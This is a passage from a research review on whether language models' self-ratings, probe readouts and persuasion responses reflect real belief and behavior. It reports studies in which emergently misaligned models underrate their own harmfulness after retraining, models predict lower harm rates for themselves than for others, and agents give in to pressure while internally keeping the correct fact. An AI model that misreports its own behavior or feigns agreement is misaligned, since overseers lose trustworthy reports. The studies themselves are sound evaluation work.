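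These correlations are across situations within each model, so they don't directly test whether self-reports rank models correctly. But they could explain why the rankings are poor. If every model describes roughly the same assistant, the remaining differences between their descriptions may not reflect differences in their behavior. Contreras suggests that training shapes how each model describes itself without making its behavior match.

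On harmful behavior, models also predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for agents in general. This bias would distort the ranking only if its size varied between models.

### Models that describe what training taught them

The best evidence that self-reports can be accurate comes from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing the behavior. The models could then describe it themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with open models and a much smaller change to the weights, in a single layer.

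After training on risky choices, the model described itself correctly in every test response. The questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and a request to rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. A model trained to write insecure code acknowledged this in 85 percent of responses. Two others had learned a game in which the player gets someone to say a secret word without saying it first. Their responses fitted the word 66 percent of the time when it was "ring" and 56 percent when it was "spring".

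Choosing between the words "risk" and "safety" is similar to choosing between a risky and a safe gamble, so the training may have pushed both answers the same way without giving the model self-knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed vector to the original model's activations was enough to produce the correct descriptions, which fits this explanation. The word game fits it less well, because the model had learned to avoid saying the word. Either way, the self-report is accurate, which is all a ranking requires. However, the effect was narrow, since vectors from the risk task produced few correct descriptions of insecure code, and vice versa.

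In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) came closer to testing whether ratings rank models correctly. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Each of the 15 versions, including the originals, rated its own harmfulness in four formats, including a choice between two labels and a numerical score. The rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79.

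| Training | Measured harmfulness (0 to 1) | Self-rated harmfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The second row is a serious exception. After retraining on correct trivia answers, the largest model was nearly harmless again (0.18), but the two smaller ones still averaged about 0.55, while self-ratings across the three sizes fell to 0.14. Someone who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining had worked. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, while a self-rating may describe typical behavior. The judge was also GPT-4.1, so the warning about relying on model judges applies here too.

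### Why fine-tuned models do better

Fine-tuning creates large differences between models, which makes them easier to rank. Suppose self-ratings correlate at 0.8 with behavior in a group of models that differ widely. In a group that differed only a fifth as much, with equally noisy ratings, the correlation would fall to 0.16 / √(0.16² + 0.6²), or about 0.26. The original GPT-4.1 models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and the most harmful version scored 0.80, a far wider spread than one would find among ordinary commercial models. But spread can't be the whole explanation, because people saw clear and stable differences in guardedness between Contreras's models, and the self-reports still didn't reflect them.

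How well ratings rank models also depends on why the models differ. In the fine-tuned models, the same training changed both the behavior and the self-description. Developers of ordinary models may train a model to describe itself as careful and helpful separately from much of what it does. Even a fine-tuned model's self-description can stop matching its behavior, as happened when further training of the trivia models restored the description faster than the behavior.

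Training a model on records of its own behavior doesn't solve the problem either. Blandfort and Pawar found that this improved the kind of prediction they trained but didn't broadly improve other kinds. The training also changed the model's behavior, so its predictions partly described how it used to behave.

Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of the same few models, which probably use a rating scale in similar ways. Contreras compared models from 17 developers, which may use it differently. A persuasion study also compares a model with itself, though without retraining it. Its ratings could therefore track changes in the model's behavior even if ratings fail to rank different models correctly.

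Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning models from several developers to the same few measured levels of caution, some far apart and some close together, and having each version rate its own caution. If the ratings ranked each model's versions correctly but differed between equally cautious models from different developers, the problem would be that models use the scale differently. If the ratings correctly ranked only the versions that were far apart, the main problem would be that some differences in caution are too small for the ratings to reflect.

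## Looking for belief in internal activations

Ratings, private answers and tool choices are all outputs, and a model can adjust any of them to accommodate its partner. Some researchers therefore use an activation probe, which reads information from the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. If a model's rating rises after an argument but its choices stay the same, a probe that could detect belief would show which of the two to trust.

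### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. To find out whether they contain information about truth, researchers can train a simple classifier:

1. They give the model many short statements, some true ("Lima is in Peru") and some false ("Lima is in Chile").
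2. They save the activations from one layer at the end of each statement. Call this list *h*.
3. They fit a list of weights *w*, one per activation, and a constant *b*, so that the formula below gives high values for true statements and low values for false ones.
4. They test the classifier on statements it was not trained on.

The formula is

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With just two activations, 1.5 and 1, weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = 0, the sum is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The classifier is called linear because it only weighs and adds. The weights define a direction among the activations, and the further a statement lies along that direction, the more likely the classifier is to label it true.

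High accuracy doesn't prove that the probe has found truth, because true and false statements may differ in other ways. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes of this general kind on statements about cities and their negations, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes were right 96 percent of the time in one version of Llama 2 and 99 percent in a larger one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the test with a classifier that saw only the wording. It was right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, which suggests that the activations contained information the classifier couldn't get from the wording.

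The probes did worse in another test, where they were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller. They were right on only 7 and 55 percent of the test statements. A classifier that had learned to detect a larger first number would get all of these wrong, as the wording-only classifier did. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes another check, in which researchers retrain a probe on arbitrary labels. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and on the arbitrary ones is called selectivity. If the gap is small, the probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding information the model already had.

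Even a good truth probe may detect something slightly different from truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes what models encode as consistency with most of their training examples, so a probe could classify a popular myth as true.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A probe can find information that does not affect the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing, which later layers never access.

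*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in vision models that count objects, how well a probe could read the count from activations did not show whether those activations affected the model's answer. The paper tested their effect by patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though the probe recovered little about the count. In the final layer, the probe could read the count accurately from the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer.

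Researchers can also remove the information a probe relies on and see whether the model behaves differently. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues that did this and found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters for the task. However, according to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, shifting activations along truth directions nudges models toward true completions, although models' predictions sometimes disagree with the encoding.

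### A premise that remains after agents give in

*Silent Dissent* applied these ideas to agents that abandon a correct answer under group pressure. The researchers first tried to read the agent's own answer, a multiple-choice letter, from its activations at the point where it stated an answer. To check this method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so it couldn't detect a known disagreement.

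The next experiment uses questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again. Nobody mentions Spain, so if Spain appears in the agent's activations, the agent must have worked it out. The experiment includes only questions that the model answered correctly at first and whose individual steps it knew.

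They read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It needs no true or false labels. Instead, it estimates which words an activation tends to make a model produce, now or later in the text. If *h* is the activation at a middle layer and *h*′ the activation at the final layer, at the same or a later token, the lens uses

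*J* = average of ∂*h*′ / ∂*h*,

which measures how much a small change in *h* changes *h*′, averaged over about a thousand varied prompts in the original work. Multiplying *h* by *J* gives an estimate of its effect on the final layer, and the model's own output step then turns this into a ranking of every token in its vocabulary. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation tends to make the model say in general, not just in one prompt.

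*Silent Dissent* measured how often the original intermediate fact (Spain) was among the top 100 tokens in the chosen layers, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated control. A score of 0.85 means the fact appeared 85 percentage points more often than the control. The researchers repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden, since an agent that could see "Madrid" might have worked back from it to Spain.

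| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score for the original fact | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score for the original fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The scores cover only agents that gave in. When their first answer was visible, these agents' activations still represented the original fact in three models, but barely did in Llama. All four models represented it when the first answer was hidden. The highest score, for Qwen3.5-4B with its first answer visible, comes from only 54 agents because the model rarely gave in under that condition. The fact was also seldom prominent. Counting only the top 10 tokens lowers the scores with the first answer visible to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 for the other three models.

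The researchers call this a represented premise instead of a belief because the results with hidden answers show that an agent can work out Spain afresh from the question. Finding Spain in the activations therefore doesn't show that the agent has kept its earlier view. The representation may just be a step in processing the words "Sagrada Familia". Agents that gave in also tended to represent the fact behind their peers' answer, and did so more than agents that had only heard the wrong answer mentioned. If representing a fact meant believing it, the same group of agents would appear to believe the facts behind both answers.

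A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer, they nearly always obeyed, and the score for the original fact fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other models, though nobody had tried to persuade them. A model that is told what to say may not work out its own answer, so a low score for the original fact can't show that the model accepted the new one.

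To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, the researchers added the lens direction for the original fact to the activations of agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for an unrelated fact. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19 and 9 percent, with margins of error that touch. The original fact did no better than the unrelated one in Gemma and had no effect in Llama. Adding the direction of the original answer worked in all four models (66 to 98 percent), so the method could change answers. The researchers chose the best-performing strength after running the tests, which probably inflates the Qwen results.

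These interventions show that the Qwen models could still get from the premise to the original answer when the premise was strengthened. They don't show that the premise was influencing the agents before it was strengthened. The lens was also no better than the agents' statements at finding correct answers in unscripted debates. In the first round after the agents had seen each other's answers, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate as the most common answer read from activations, in all four models.

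### Facts implanted by prompting and by training

*Silent Dissent* looked for traces of an old view. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked when a new one deserves to be called a belief. They used three criteria:

- generality: the model uses the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning a false baking temperature;
- robustness: it keeps to the fact when someone challenges it or asks it to examine its own beliefs;
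- internal representation: its activations for the fact resemble those for statements it already treats as true.

Researchers compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting put a persuasive description of the fact in the model's instructions. Model editing altered specific weights. Synthetic document finetuning trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true. The facts ranged from claims about events after the model's training data ended to "egregious" claims that contradict basic science.

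| Method | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge | Classified as true by an ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly, except egregious facts | Often abandoned | Mostly, except the most egregious facts |
| Model editing | Rarely | Rarely | Less often |
| Training on documents | Mostly, except egregious facts | Mostly, except some egregious facts | Mostly, except the most egregious facts |

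Of the three, prompting is the closest to persuasion because it changes only the context. One false claim the researchers implanted was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52 to 48 percent. In one published exchange, the prompted model says that the amendment passed. The researchers then tell it that another model with some false beliefs wrote this reply, and ask what is wrong with the reply. The prompted model answers that voters defeated the amendment, with 59 percent against, while the model trained on documents still says that it passed.

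Either the related tasks or the ordinary truth probe alone would suggest that prompting and training worked about equally well. Slocum and colleagues trained this probe on 200 true and false statements on general subjects, and it classified most of the prompted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the prompted model knows the implanted facts are false, partly because it gives them up so easily.

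That conclusion may be too strong, because a challenge is also new text in the context, and the model may simply be agreeing with it. In another test, a simulated web search returned text supporting the false fact, and this strongly affected even the unmodified model, which had the correct information. A useful control would challenge true statements in the same way, for example by saying that a correct reply came from a model with false beliefs. If the model gives up the true statement as readily as the implanted one, the challenge is weak evidence of which it believed.

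Slocum and colleagues also told an unmodified model to pretend to believe the false facts, and it passed many of their tests. But when a wrong answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model relied on several kinds of false fact much less than the trained model did. A persuasion study could use this test by having the model choose between actions, one of which would be harmful if the claim were false.

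A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it actually weakens with the square of distance) used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Taken alone, the calculations would suggest that the model accepted the law, while the critique would suggest that it had only learned to repeat the claim. The model may have no single belief about the law, and the two tasks may draw on different parts of what it has learned.

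In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had left alone. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true from false statements, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Those it missed were all plausible and had been implanted by document training. They were all the plausible events set after the training data ended and three of the five set earlier.

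Detecting a fact in this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Some of the signal in one such probe came from how normal or surprising the text was, and the generated documents contained unusually many words that indicate surprise. The probe may have detected the documents' style instead of the model's view of the fact.

### Truth readouts that change during a conversation

Both studies depend on a readout meaning the same thing in every context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found that it may not (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic facts, giving Gemma 3 27B both the right and the wrong answer to each. The probe worked well until they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, which made the probe's readings reverse too. To correct this,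 they retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it could tell right answers from wrong whichever way the model was supposed to reply.

They then replayed conversations in which a model claims to be conscious or talks about the spiritual power of chakras. After each turn, they calculated a margin for a set of questions:

margin = Σ [score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer].

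The score is the probe's output before conversion to a probability. If a correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 3. For general questions, the margin stayed positive throughout. For questions related to the conversation, it became negative, even with the improved probe. Gemma's accuracy changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after the conversation |
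|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The general-facts figure was 95 percent after either conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, though if a persuader had produced these changes, the answers and the probe would together look like strong evidence of acceptance. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. It is implausible that Gemma changed its mind each time. Readings changed much less after science fiction stories on similar subjects, which the model told without speaking as a character. However, the evidence comes from a few conversations, and the researchers did not test whether these representations caused the model's answers.

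Ordinary follow-up questions can also change a probe's output. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, and used it unchanged after a second message from the user. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user supplied.

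Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps an answer, not whether the answer is true. This explains the higher readings for repeated errors, but probably not all the results. The estimate fell by 0.35 when a user talked the model out of a correct answer, which would be expected if the probe still contained some information about truth. The rise for repeated errors also held up on new questions in only two of the six models tested this way, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

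Tran compared the probe with three other signals before and after a user argued for a wrong answer. Each figure below is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Signal from Qwen2.5-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.85 | 0.63 |
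| Probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Probability the model gives that its answer is true | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The last signal was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false. When the user's argument made the model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average. The model was giving the user's answer while rating it as almost certainly false, which is what compliance would look like. On this test, asking the model a well-chosen question was more informative than examining its activations, although the table covers only one model and 195 questions.

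Other work points to changes in the truth direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared the direction with and without added context in four models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers, so a probe trained on one would measure little of the other, but they converged in the middle layers. Tran also cites a 2026 study by Sarkar and colleagues in which one model's assertion shifted its partner's internal representation of whether a claim was true.

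A probe can fail to find information that is still present in a model's activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model was always supposed to give allies the opposite of the true answer. A probe trained only on those cases couldn't separate the truth from the prescribed answer, because one perfectly predicted the other. A probe trained on a mixture of contexts, with labelled examples involving rivals, recovered the truth perfectly from the model's final layer. The mixture required more training data, and the result comes from one task.

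### Using a probe to settle a disagreement

Suppose a model's rating of a false claim rises after an argument, but the model still doesn't bet on the claim. A truth probe trained on isolated statements can't settle whether the model now believes the claim. If the probe classifies the claim as true, that seems to support the rating, though the probe could be responding to the model role-playing someone who agrees. If the probe still classifies the claim as false, the information it detects may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on what the model does.

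A more useful probe needs training examples in which the truth of a statement, the model's answer and the role it is playing vary independently. These should include true statements that the model denies when instructed to, false ones that it endorses, and arguments in which it takes each side in turn. Researchers should test the probe on claims and conversations that it was not trained on, and check that its readings for unrelated facts stay the same while the model is being persuaded.

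They can then take the reading in its own branch of the conversation, although Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that posing a question may itself shift a model's representations. The remaining test is whether the reading helps predict behavior. With one data point per claim, researchers can fit

change in choices = *a* + *b* × change in rating + *c* × change in probe reading.

If *c* is close to zero and precisely estimated, the probe does not improve on the rating in predicting the model's choices. If *c* is clearly positive, the probe contains information that the rating lacks, and shifting the activations along the probe's direction would test whether that information influences the choices. Behavior is the standard here because it is part of what acceptance means.

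This approach works best for factual claims, but much persuasion research concerns opinions. "Police body cameras should be optional" has no agreed label of true or false, and the output of a probe trained on the locations of cities may not mean anything for such a statement. Researchers could instead train a probe on policies that the model endorses and rejects, but those labels would come from the model's own ratings and have the same faults. Slocum and colleagues note that their methods have also been tested only on isolated facts, not on beliefs about what people should do.

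## Using ratings in persuasion studies with people and simulated people

Probes, private answers and branching help show whether a rating reflects the model's own view. Many persuasion studies address other questions, such as which persuader works best on people or how the public would react to a message. Researchers use ratings in three ways, and what a rating has to predict depends on the use.

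| Use of the rating | A typical conclusion | What the rating change has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how persuadable a model is | "This model is easily talked out of its position" | The same model's answers and actions while the exchange is in context |
| Scoring a persuader, with a model as persuadee | "Persuader A is more persuasive than persuader B" | Which persuader would move the intended audience further |
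| Replacing human participants | "This message would raise public support by five points" | How far people's ratings would move, and what people would do if the conclusion is about action |

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) is an example of the first use. One agent tries to change other agents' beliefs, and the study tracks how its influence spreads or fades over repeated contact. If the question is only how agents affect each other, it doesn't matter whether people would react the same way.

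A model's agreement ratings can be useful for scoring persuaders even if they don't reflect acceptance. A model that merely accommodates its partner could still rank persuaders correctly, as long as it gives way most to those that people find convincing. The ranking could also be wrong even when the model's choices follow its ratings perfectly, if the model responds to features of an argument that people ignore. Using models in place of human participants is harder, because the size of the change has to be right as well as the order.

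The last two uses are usually meant to study people, and often to predict what they will do. If people's ratings didn't predict their actions, even a model that reproduced those ratings exactly would be a poor guide to what people do.

### People's attitudes and people's actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, language models tried to persuade participants to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it on seven-point scales. They could then sign the petition on a separate website, and the researchers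 counted a signature only if the participant entered a name and email address and submitted the form.

| Behavior, compared with the control group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Share of a study bonus donated to the organization | +4.9 percentage points | not measured |
| Directing charity money to the organization instead of an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
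| Clicks in a tedious task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The effect on clicking depended partly on a petition about child poverty and was no longer significant without it. In the second experiment, support also increased, by 0.15 standard deviations for the petition and 0.18 for the organization.

The conversations changed both attitudes and behavior on average, but the size of the attitude effect didn't predict the size of the behavioral one. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18. With so few conditions, a moderate link remains possible in both experiments, since the 95 percent intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79.

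Comparing prompts gives better evidence because each condition pools many more people. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other prompts, but the two raised signing by almost the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, the information strategy was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures (+16.2 points). The strategy that got the most signatures let the model combine all the others (+23.7 points). A researcher who had only the ratings would have recommended the wrong strategy for collecting signatures.

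An exploratory analysis also found that attitudes changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already had. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues relate this to a distinction in political science between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilization, which gets supporters to act. Supporters' ratings had less room to rise, but a robustness check indicated that this ceiling didn't explain the pattern. Ratings can therefore understate a persuader's influence as well as overstate it. For example, all eight strategies increased signing, but some had no significant effect on attitudes.

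These results give less support for using ratings than the older experiments on intentions did, where treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more. One reason may be that support for a petition is an attitude toward a cause, while an intention concerns the act itself. Another is that the strategies differed too little in their effects on behavior for ratings to predict much, as did the persuasion techniques that Geng and colleagues tried on GPT-5.

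### A persuader that won on both measures

Sometimes the same persuader has the larger effect on both ratings and behavior. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. In one experiment, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI raised it by a further 5.9. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

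The AI's effect was about 1.9 times the canvassers' on ratings and 3.2 times on donations. The ratings correctly predicted which persuader would raise more money, but not how much more. With only two kinds of persuader, two unrelated measures would rank them the same way half the time. The AI's instructions also differed between the experiments. It gave information about the policy to change attitudes, but explained what a donation would achieve to raise money, an approach that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had already tested on behavior. The result therefore doesn't show that whatever works best on ratings will also work best on donations.

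The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. Researchers can't test a model's acceptance this way, because its change of view ends when the conversation leaves its context. For people, the follow-up is evidence that the 1.9 points that lasted were a real change, but it doesn't show how much of the original 12.9 points was compliance and how much was a real change that faded.

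### Pooling different outcomes as persuasion

Reviews that combine persuasion studies can hide the difference between what people say and what they do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders and found almost no average difference (0.02 standard deviations, 95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.09). Ten of the 12 outcomes were attitudes, one was an intention, and one was a behavior, how often people taking a quiz complied with the persuader. Two of the ten attitude outcomes were ratings of how effective a message seemed, not ratings of its claim.

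The average therefore almost entirely reflects what people say. The review tested whether results varied with the model, the type of conversation and the subject, but not whether they varied with the type of outcome. The only behavioral result was also the only one from a quiz, so such a test could not have separated the effect of measuring behavior from the effect of the quiz.

Future reviews could pool attitudes and behavior separately if more studies measured both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured both in 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. After discussing public policy, finance or health with a model, participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then chose whether to make each of two commitments, one in principle and one involving money. The researchers found that the model could change both beliefs and behavior.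 How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success, so counting tactics in a persuader's messages can't replace measuring the messages' effect on the audience. The researchers also argue that tests on simulated users are limited by the quality of the simulation.

### Artificial participants who changed too much

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, gave the same survey to three groups of about 1,200 participants and tried the same persuasion on them. The first group was American adults (1,129 after exclusions). The second was "simulated" participants, which were language models playing characters based on those adults' answers. The third was "synthetic" participants, which were models playing invented characters. Each participant either read a text or chatted with a model that encouraged them to use less plastic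 and act on climate change.

The table shows average changes that the researchers give when comparing the types of chat, as a percentage of each scale.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption, self-rated | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Single-use plastic habits, self-reported | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

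People hardly changed, while the artificial participants changed a lot. Basing the artificial participants' characters on real people reduced this exaggeration on the first three outcomes but didn't remove it.

The last row is the most revealing, because a short chat can't change how much plastic someone has been using. People's reports stayed the same. The artificial participants' reports fell by about a fifth or a sixth of the scale, presumably because they now claimed to use less plastic, and the researchers suspect a bias toward socially desirable answers. Asking about something the conversation can't have affected is an easy way to check any simulation. If the answer changes, some of the other changes are probably spurious too.

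The simulated participants weren't much use for choosing a strategy either. Before the main study, Doudkin and colleagues tested seven strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and kept the four that did best. These four made almost no detectable difference with real people. Across the four strategies, the effects on self-reported habits in simulated participants and in people had a correlation of −0.97. This is weak evidence that the ranking was reversed, because the correlation rests on four points, the researchers tested several outcomes, and the effects on people were too small to rank reliably.

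### Why the starting stance matters

Simulations don't always exaggerate. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) matched each of 391 UK participants with a model given that person's demographics, personality and starting stance. The person and the model read the same three Reddit comments about universal basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs, and the researchers compared their final stances on a five-point scale. Five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction, but the models' estimates of individuals' final stances were off by an average of 0.64 points (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.90 points (Llama-3.3-70B).

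The models changed their stance more often than people did, but in smaller steps. This may help explain the different result in the climate study. Pohl and colleagues used sets of comments that leaned for, against or neither way, so frequent small changes could cancel out. In the climate study, every message pushed in the same, socially approved direction, so small changes would have added up. The two studies also used different models and instructions, so this is only a possible explanation.

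When the models had to generate each person's starting stance from demographics and personality, they reproduced neither the starting stances nor the changes. A before-and-after simulation therefore needs a real first rating for each person. This is a problem for simulations with many rounds, because a model produces every starting stance from the second round on. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy simulation drift.

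### Predicting which replies change a poster's mind

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used data from people who had confirmed a change of view without using a rating scale. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, in which only one reply had earned a delta. Eight models played the post's author and judged each reply separately.

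Agreement between the models and the posters (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50 percent and the models were right about 54 to 59 percent of the time.

How persuadable a model seemed depended heavily on its role. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted about 80 percent of the replies. As an outside observer, it predicted that only about 20 percent would persuade the poster. Its accuracy was almost the same in both roles (54 and 53 percent). All eight models were more resistant as observers, which fits the idea that models tend to accommodate arguments addressed to them directly. A study that reported only the share of successful replies could have described the same model as easy or hard to persuade, depending on the role it was given.

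Posters were more likely to award a delta to replies that introduced new content, while models responded more to replies that stayed close to the original post. A model standing in for the poster would tend to give higher scores to persuaders that repeat the poster's terms than to those that add something new. Replies that used only emotional appeals worked on people 42 percent of the time and on models 24 percent of the time, though only about 1 percent of replies were of this type.

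Despite the low kappas, the models may not be much worse than people at this task. The models had no information about the posters beyond the post, and a person might also struggle to predict a stranger's reaction. Some replies without a delta may have succeeded later in the discussion. A delta is also a public statement rather than an action, so even a perfect match wouldn't show what the posters went on to do.

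### Simulated people who say one thing and play another

A simulation of behavior can fail even if the simulated answers to survey questions look sensible. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this with the Trust Game, which economists use to measure trust. The first player receives $10 and chooses how much to send to a second player, and sending more shows more trust. The amount sent triples before it reaches the second player, who decides how much to return.

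The researchers first asked each model how traits such as age, education and openness would affect the amount people send. They then had the model play the first player as 50 different characters and checked whether the groups it had predicted would send more did so. When the researchers asked for predictions in dollar amounts, the median rank correlation across traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are rough, partly because some traits, such as US citizenship, have only two levels, so their correlation can only be 1 or −1.

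The models also mispredicted how much the traits would matter. In their predictions, openness explained about 55 percentage points more of the variation in the amounts than it did in play. In a second test, each model predicted its own moves as one character over six rounds, against a partner that returned a fixed sum. In most cases, the predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went.

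Adding the stated beliefs to the character's instructions made play more consistent with those beliefs in both Llama models, but in Gemma the correlation fell from 0.40 to zero. When the researchers supplied slightly altered beliefs instead, play followed them poorly in all three models (0.30 at best). So a researcher who states in the prompt that older people are more trusting can't assume that the older characters will play more trustingly.

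These models were fairly small, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder did find that stronger models' decisions closely matched their stated probabilities. But a model that substitutes for people must also resemble them, and a model could act on its stated belief in every round while saying and doing different things than a person would.

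### Reading a table of results

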